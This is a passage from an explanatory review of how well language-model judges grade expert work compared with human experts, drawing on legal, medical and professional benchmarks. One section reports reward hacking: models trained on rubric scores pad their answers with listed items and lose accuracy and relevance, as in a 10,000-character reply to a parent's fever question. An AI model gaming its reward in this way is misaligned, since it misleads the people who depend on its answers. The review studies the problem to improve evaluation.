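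For GDPval, the test of office work, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader on GPT-5 to choose between a model's deliverable and a professional's. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from MedHELM, a benchmark of medical tasks, where a jury of language models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other.

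The most favourable result for automated judges comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports written by an AI system. To check its judgements, the researchers recruited 50 people online with a graduate degree and a background in computing or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5's judgements matched the majority's on eight of the ten pairs.

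| Study | What the raters decided | Judge with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (kappa) | Whether an answer meets one criterion | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| GDPval (agreement rate, half credit if only one rater calls a tie) | Which deliverable is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| MedHELM (intraclass correlation) | Scores on a rating scale | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Research reports (agreement rate) | Which report is better | 68% | 58% |

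A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose there are two possible verdicts on each answer, most experts would favor the same one, and each expert independently reaches that consensus verdict 80% of the time. Two experts agree when both reach it or both miss it, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A judge that always gave the consensus verdict would agree with an individual expert 80% of the time, because only the expert would make mistakes.

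On these assumptions, a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as a typical expert. The GDPval grader is somewhat less accurate. If we ignore ties, the experts' 70.8% agreement with each other means that each reaches the consensus verdict about 82% of the time, and the grader's 65.7% agreement with experts means that it does so about 74% of the time.

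The evidence from the research reports is thin. With only ten pairs, the judge's true agreement with individual experts could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58% agreement with one another. At 58%, the five raters can have been unanimous on at most three pairs, so GPT-5.5 often matched only a narrow majority.

### When the human raters are the weak link

Some human raters are a poor standard because they do the job badly. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models write the headings in briefs to the US Supreme Court, where each heading states an argument in a sentence. An automated judge, o3-mini, scored headings from 1 to 5 using published advice on writing briefs. Human assessors with relevant expertise got the same instructions but seldom reached a consensus. Some gave generic or irrelevant reasons, and the researchers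 suspected that some had used AI tools.

One of the paper's authors, with a suitable background, then rated how fair each score was. The team shuffled the scores and paraphrased the reasons for them to make it harder for the reviewer to tell whose they were. For headings that summarise an argument, the judge's scores averaged 4.6 out of 5 for fairness, and the human assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For headings that supply a missing argument, the judge averaged 4.9, and the assessors' averages ranged from 3.1 to 4.3.

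This is good evidence that an automated judge can beat careless raters, but weaker evidence that it can beat lawyers who take the task seriously. The result also depends on one reviewer, who belonged to the team that designed the judge. The reviewer saw reasons as well as scores, and a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any score.

### What physicians disagree about

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades by 186 physicians to find out where their disagreement comes from. Each grade records whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians graded 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion and disagreed on 22.5% of them.

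The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians grading at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Their actual disagreement rate of 22.5% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.36, well below the 0.589 for the PRBench experts.

Borgohain and Mariathas then broke down the variation in the grades by source. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of it, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The other 81.8% came from the individual case.

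The 81.8% is the variation left after accounting for the physician and the criterion. Not all of it is disagreement, because part comes from real differences between answers, which both physicians may have seen. A split rate of 22.5% implies that disagreement over the same case makes up roughly 60% of all the variation, so about 20 of the 81.8 points must be differences on which the physicians agreed.

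The rest combines two kinds of noise. A physician may react to a particular case differently from colleagues, or may grade the same case differently on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so the two can't be separated. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

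The researchers had more success with missing information. For part of the data, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Experts split 28.0% of the time when context was missing or wording was unclear, and 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty. The odds of a split (the share of splits divided by the share of agreements) were therefore 0.39 and 0.15, or 2.55 times as high with missing context or unclear wording. Genuine medical ambiguity left the odds practically unchanged.

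For example, the man who asked about a ketogenic diet didn't name his tablets, so a dietitian who assumes he takes an SGLT2 inhibitor might fail an answer that another dietitian, who assumes a different drug, would pass. But when the evidence is unsettled, both can agree that a good answer should say so, and the criterion may even require it.

Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. They still agreed on 72% of the cases with missing or unclear information. No one supplied the missing facts and had the same cases graded again, so we don't know how many disagreements that would prevent. Medical specialty, answer length and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement even less well.

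The main limit of the data is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two physicians disagree, we can't tell whether a hundred physicians would have split evenly, which would mean the case is contested, or 95 to 5, which would suggest that one of the two graders made a mistake.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of only 0.709 when grading HealthBench is due more to disagreement among physicians than to any weakness of the model. A rough calculation from their figures partly supports this. Two physicians who disagree on 22.5% of cases would have a macro F1 of about 0.68 with each other, so GPT-4.1 does about as well as a second physician. But a grader that matched both physicians whenever they agreed, and one of them whenever they disagreed, would reach about 0.84, so GPT-4.1 must also misjudge a fair number of cases on which the physicians agree.

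### Two judges that are right equally often

The argument from noise assumes that a judge's errors are as random as an expert's. To see why this matters, suppose model A writes short answers and model B writes long ones. Experts compare 100 pairs of their answers and prefer A's in 60.

Two automated judges each agree with the experts on 75 of the 100 pairs. Judge R errs at random, so its 25 errors are split between the two models' wins in proportion to how many each model has. Judge L errs only by favouring the longer answer, so all 25 of its errors are on pairs where the experts preferred A.

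| | Experts | Judge R | Judge L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in B's favour | | 15 | 25 |
| Errors in A's favour | | 10 | 0 |
| Wins for A | 60 | 55 | 35 |
| Wins for B | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Kappa with the experts | | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Judge R understates A's lead but ranks the models correctly. Judge L reverses the order, even though it has the same agreement rate as Judge R and a slightly higher kappa. A developer who looked only at agreement would have no reason to avoid Judge L.

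More data helps only with Judge R. With 100 pairs, chance would put B ahead about one time in eight, and with 1,000 pairs almost never. With Judge L, 1,000 pairs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Length is only an example, and Norman and colleagues found little sign of length bias in the judges they tested. Any feature the judge favors, such as headings or a familiar prose style, can have the same effect if it is more common in one model's answers. The automated judge that ranked human literature reviews eighth out of ten seems to have made this kind of error.

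GDPval's grader may have a similar problem. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed less well with experts when it graded the work of OpenAI's more capable models. They connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers, which would matter a great deal when comparing OpenAI's models with other companies'. But lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader's errors favoured those models. The experts also agreed less with one another about the work of capable models, which is harder to tell from a professional's.

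Researchers can't always recognise a biased judge from the ranking it produces. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five automated judges compared nine AI systems in 4,000 pairings that people had also voted on. The median kappa between a judge and the human votes was only 0.217. Yet two of the judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the human votes did, as we would expect if most of their errors were random and cancelled out. Two other judges reversed six pairs, and the fifth reversed 15.

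Random error could explain even the worst of these rankings, because nine systems are too few to tell random from systematic error by the ranking alone. Researchers have to check the individual verdicts, for example by counting how many errors favour each system, as in the table above.

Repeating the verdicts doesn't reveal such a bias either, just as it didn't for the judges that steadily favoured one position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on 86% of repeated trials at a setting that allows some randomness, but different judges agreed on only 76% of items. Much of the difference between judges therefore seems to be stable.

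### Agreeing on criteria without agreeing on the answer

Some of the closest matches between automated judges and experts are on narrow questions, such as PRBench's true-or-false criteria. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to a computer break-in, a security expert and automated judges scored the agents' work on 60 checkpoints. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.94, and their scores differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints.

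Agreement tends to fall as the task becomes more open-ended. In the review by Li and colleagues, agreement between automated judges and experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured clinical documents, but only from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. These figures mix different measures, so only the trend is informative.

High agreement on criteria doesn't imply agreement about which answer is better. Suppose a lawyer and an automated judge check two memos against the same 17 criteria and agree on every one, giving a kappa of 1. Both memos meet 15 of the criteria. The lawyer may still strongly prefer the memo that opens with the decisive argument, while the automated judge prefers the one with the fuller background section.

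The PRBench result therefore supports using an automated judge to apply a list that experts have written, but it can't show that the judge would choose the same answer as an expert who had no list. Studies that asked for an overall choice have had mixed results. In the study of dietitians and psychologists, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 11 or 12 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. GDPval's grader fell 5 points short on the same comparison, while GPT-5.5 was 10 points ahead on the research reports. These studies used different models and kinds of work, and two of them compared very few pairs, so the results don't establish a trend over time.

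### How many experts it takes

Expert agreement also depends on the quality in question. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated 900 answers to questions about a German guideline on oral cancer. The intraclass correlation was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity. Both figures describe the average of three reviewers, which is more stable than one reviewer's score. A standard formula links the two, where r is the reliability of a single rater and k is the number of raters:

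reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The implied reliability of a single reviewer is about 0.89 for accuracy but only 0.48 for clarity. One reviewer would be nearly enough to judge the accuracy of these answers, but not their clarity.

Experts can disagree even about accuracy. The diabetes specialists who rated a model's advice agreed more about empathy than about accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of advice on care after childbirth, three clinical experts agreed poorly on correctness and safety, even though they had calibrated their ratings beforehand. Nearly all the answers to standard guideline questions had scored high, which probably left the experts with only small differences to judge.

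The same formula shows how far a panel can make up for disagreement. If MedHELM's 0.43 is the reliability of one clinician, the average of five clinicians' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.79, and the average of ten about 0.88. So experts who often disagree can still provide a good standard if enough of them rate each answer. But as with the lawyers' pooled verdicts in *JudgmentBench*, a larger panel can't remove a bias that its members share.

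Many health studies use far fewer raters. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated language models' answers, and 22 of those studies had only one or two raters. Agreement can't be measured with one rater, and if two raters disagree, there is no majority. Three studies described their raters in too little detail for the reviewers to classify them.

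Five of the 71 studies didn't define the qualities that the raters were scoring. Others used the same word for different things, so "usefulness" could mean relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another. Two raters who read such a word differently will disagree even if they have the same opinion of the answer. Some studies also reported that raters had too little training or couldn't tell neighbouring points on the scale apart. Better instructions could prevent some of this disagreement, so a low agreement figure from such a study may understate how well experts can agree.

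In some studies, clinicians also rated how easy an answer was to understand or how well it suited patients. Even if the clinicians agreed closely with one another, patients can see these qualities differently, as the cancer patients who disliked GPT-4's replies did.

Studies that use automated judges in health care have similar gaps. Li and colleagues found that 13 of 49 such studies involved no human experts and the rest involved a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 reported no test for bias, and only one tested whether its judge favoured longer answers.

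Twenty-seven studies relied only on judges from OpenAI's GPT family. Li and colleagues warn that a judge and the model it grades may have learned from the same data and so miss the same errors. A GPT judge could then pass a wrong dose in another GPT model's answer, and two or three experts checking a small sample might not catch it.

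## Can an automated judge be made to grade as experts do?

Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist changed its agreement with the experts by only about one question in 25. Researchers have had more success giving the judge something an expert has written, such as a reference answer, a list of criteria or a graded example.

DeCE (decomposed criteria-based evaluation) asks the least of experts, because it needs only a reference answer to each question. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, tested it on 224 American legal questions. Attorneys wrote the reference answers and marked which information was required and which was merely helpful, such as additional supporting cases. A language model then works out two scores:

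- For recall, it turns the required information into criteria and counts how many the answer meets.
- For precision, it splits the answer into separate claims and counts how many the reference answer supports.

In one example, about medical malpractice in Minnesota, the answer meets three of four criteria, a recall of 0.75. The reference supports four of its six claims, a precision of 0.67. Yu and colleagues combine the two in a measure that gives recall more weight:

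F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Here F2 is 0.73. Lawyers with at least ten years' experience checked 100 answers for precision and recall, and DeCE's F2 scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the lawyers'. A judge that gave one overall score from 0 to 4 reached only 0.35. Two other methods that scored precision and recall, but without criteria specific to the question, reached 0.42 and 0.48. The specific criteria therefore seem to help more than splitting the score into precision and recall.

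The real gain is probably smaller. The lawyers' F2 was calculated in the same way as DeCE's, which put the single overall score at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues also chose F2 partly because DeCE matched the lawyers better on recall (0.80) than on precision (0.69). Only one lawyer checked each answer, so the study couldn't measure how closely lawyers agree with each other.

Experts reviewed all 979 criteria the model had extracted and revised just 11.95% of them. Some revisions allowed for other valid precedents, which is where a reference answer is most likely to fail. If an answer cites a good case the attorney didn't think of, its precision drops as if the case were invented. DeCE also has no score for tone or clarity, so even if its scores matched the lawyers' perfectly, they would leave out much of what experts value.

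### Adding the expert's own checklist

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 11 kinds of task, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note, each with a rubric that experts designed or validated. The rubric for case summaries has 26 items and took more than ten hours of expert work. Each of the benchmark's 1,050 samples has a human-written reference.

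One language model copies out what an answer contains on each item, such as the remedy the plaintiff wants. GPT-4o then compares this with the reference's content for that item. Models wrote something on more than 67% of the required items, but the best of the 11 averaged an F1 (precision and recall weighted equally) of only 26.8%. Checking only whether an answer covered each topic would have given them far too much credit.

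To justify using GPT-4o alone, Ruan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and found agreement (kappa) of 0.81 to 0.89. This shows that the two automated judges agree with each other, but not that a lawyer would agree with either. The method can also fail when the first model misses a passage, or when a case depends on something the general rubric doesn't mention.

Better evidence that rubrics improve agreement comes from law exams. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews ways to grade open-ended legal answers and rates a rubric written for the individual task as the strongest way to bring an automated judge closer to human graders. In one of the studies reviewed, giving GPT-5 the sample solution and grading scheme for German exams raised its agreement with the human graders (weighted kappa) from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the study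 had only 87 exam scripts, and the same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. In another study, of four American law exams, the professor's rubric raised GPT-5's correlation with the professor's grades from 0.66–0.80 to 0.78–0.93.

Models are less good at writing the rubrics. According to Nagl, models have written worse rubrics than experts in the comparisons so far, none of which gave the models a sample solution. DeCE's criteria may have needed few corrections because an attorney had already decided what the answer should contain.

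A rubric also has to allow for two rules in German examination law. An examiner must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, or penalise the same error twice. Suppose a student wrongly decides that a contract is void, then correctly works out what follows if it is. An automated judge that compares each step with the sample solution would take off points at every step. Nagl found no tests of automated graders of legal answers on such cases.

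### Showing the judge a graded answer

ShotJudge, the grading method in ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), requires the most expert work. The benchmark has 1,346 professional tasks, each with a reference answer and a rubric that experts developed from a model's draft. For ShotJudge, experts also grade GPT-5's answer on every criterion and explain each verdict, and senior experts check the grades. The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives this graded answer before it grades another model's answer to the same task. The example can show the judge how strictly the expert applies the rubric, for instance whether a brief mention of a risk meets a criterion about risk.

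ShotJudge agreed with experts more often than it disagreed, by 52.0 percentage points. If there were no ties, it agreed 76% of the time. *Xpertbench* describes this as significantly better than judges without an example, but this figure doesn't show how much better. The method required so much expert work that ByteDance used it on only 245 tasks.

A single example may also give the judge too little information. If GPT-5 failed a criterion, the example shows what the expert rejects but not what the expert would accept. The judge might also give high marks to any answer that resembles GPT-5's, even in its weak parts. Adding a second graded answer of different quality would reduce both risks but take more expert time.

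### Does the judge read the answer?

These methods work only if the judge checks the answer against the criteria. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a simple classifier on the text of HealthBench's criteria, without the conversations or answers. The classifier still predicted an automated judge's verdicts better than chance.

That alone isn't alarming. Physicians' grades on HealthBench also depended partly on the criterion, so a classifier could probably predict some of their verdicts too.

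More worryingly, the judge often failed to change its verdict when it should have. The researchers had a model write two answers to the same question, one that met a criterion and one that violated it, and the verdict switched in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict switched in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A small model wrote the pairs, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked their quality. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so a stronger one might do much better.

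Still, anyone who uses an automated judge can run this test, and it can reveal a fault that the agreement rate hides when most answers meet a criterion.

Adding more judges helps little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a cheap typed decision model. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been independent. A vote among the judges did not clearly improve on the best single judge. Passing Jev's least confident verdicts to another judge often saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

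Most of the material was dialogue and learners' essays, not professional advice. Some of the "errors" may have been defensible, since the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several ratings. But where experts do agree, a second automated judge is unlikely to correct the first.

The judges may share some errors because their instructions left out rules of thumb that the human raters followed. Human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of their ratings of the learners' essays, while the language-model judges did so in at most 4.2%. The judges were also stricter on some criteria than on others, and compared worst with human raters on the criteria they graded most strictly. This link disappeared after Rao and Callison-Burch corrected the judges' scores separately for each criterion.

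### When the score becomes a training target

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. The model writes several answers to a question, an automated judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any quality the rubric omits can then get worse without affecting the score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, graded the answers, much of the apparent progress in medicine was false. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in training and 65% at the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, or for something the answer merely implied. With a stronger judge, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

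A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, however. When the three stronger models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original's on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
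| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage in medicine to scoring answers by adding up points. After training, a small model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which the training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

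The researchers also edited answers from the untrained model to see what raised or lowered the reward. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis, raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model therefore gains by adding items even if it leaves out the advice that matters. PRBench's scores have the same weakness, which only distorts a ranking, but in a training reward it shapes how the model answers patients.

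Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% hardly changed its score on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the training criteria, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost score. A fuller version, which also gave a group no points if the answer had a specified failure such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

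Language models graded the answers in both experiments. Doctors might mind the extra length less, or the factual errors more. The harm depends on the field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two automated judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but almost always preferred the trained model's creative and other writing.

New ratings by people are more encouraging, though not for medicine. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70.0% of comparisons. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human annotator preferred the trained model on 72 of 100 science questions and the original on six. But the annotator saw the rubric's headings and a reference answer, which may have drawn attention to the qualities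 the training had rewarded.

Two medical experts found the training criteria in *ConRub-Med* (2026) more clinically relevant than those from a simpler method. They didn't rate the trained model's answers, and the paper warns that its results don't establish safety for patients. That caution seems right, because a model can satisfy sensible criteria with an answer no doctor would give, as in the fever example. It also isn't clear whether pairwise preferences would be a safer training signal for professional work. Yang and colleagues point out that few data sets contain both kinds of judgement from the same experts.

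### How one team divided the work

Even a team that values experts may use them sparingly. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed three developers for 12 weeks as they built a chatbot that advises university teachers. The experts were mainly consultants from the university's teaching centre.

The developers first drafted criteria from online advice but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to revise the draft for an automated judge. The experts made the criteria more descriptive and noticed where the judge's scores differed from their own. But they couldn't immediately see how changing the wording affected the scores, so most of their edits were small. Some also lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria.

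Next, the team asked experts to rate whole conversations, but the experts found it too tedious to read everything, decide which criteria applied and justify each rating. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. They also adjusted the automated judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. The technical lead still found that small changes to the prompt could change the scores.

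This division of labour reserved the experts' time for setting the standard, which neither the developers nor the automated judge could do well. But it left few expert ratings for checking whether the developers had understood that standard. If the developers and the judge misunderstood it in the same way, they would agree with each other, and the judge would wrongly appear to grade as experts do.

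The team also considered dropping criteria on which most answers got perfect scores, because those criteria didn't help tell two models apart. That makes sense for a comparison, but a perfect score may only mean that the judge is too lenient. Unless an expert checks the scores, the team could drop the criterion the judge grades worst.

### A procedure the evidence supports

First, at least two experts grade the same answers independently, before they see the judge's verdicts. The team then compares the judge's grades with the experts' on each criterion separately. In an invented example, two dietitians and an automated judge check 100 answers against ten criteria. The judge agrees with each dietitian on 95% of answers for nine of the criteria, but on only 55% for the tenth, whether the answer warns adequately of risk. Its average agreement is 91%, so a team that looked only at the average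 would miss this serious weakness.

The next step depends on how often the dietitians agree with each other. If they agree on 90% of the warnings, the problem is the judge, and the team can give it clearer instructions or graded examples, or leave that criterion to people. If they agree on only 57%, the criterion may be unclear or the dietitians may have different standards, and a better judge wouldn't resolve their disagreement. When a judge's scores are consistently too high, as they were for patent drafts, subtracting a fixed amount may help. But changing the weights of the criteria changes the standard itself, and Nagl argues that the examiner must approve such a change.

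The team then needs a sample that it hasn't used to adjust the judge, preferably with new tasks as well as new answers. Otherwise, the judge may match the experts only on the answers used to adjust it. At 90% agreement, the margin of error for each criterion is about 6 percentage points with 100 answers and about 11 with 30. Experts have to repeat the check when the judge changes. Nagl cites a case in which model updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

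If the scores serve as training rewards, some experts should also compare the old and new models' answers without seeing the rubric, because experts who only check one criterion at a time might approve the 10,000-character reply about the baby.

Finally, the report on the judge should show how often the experts disagreed and on which criteria, not just the majority verdict. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam answers in which three examiners read an unclear grading rule in two defensible ways. Of 26 automated judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. This result would have looked like a success if the judges had been compared only with the majority.
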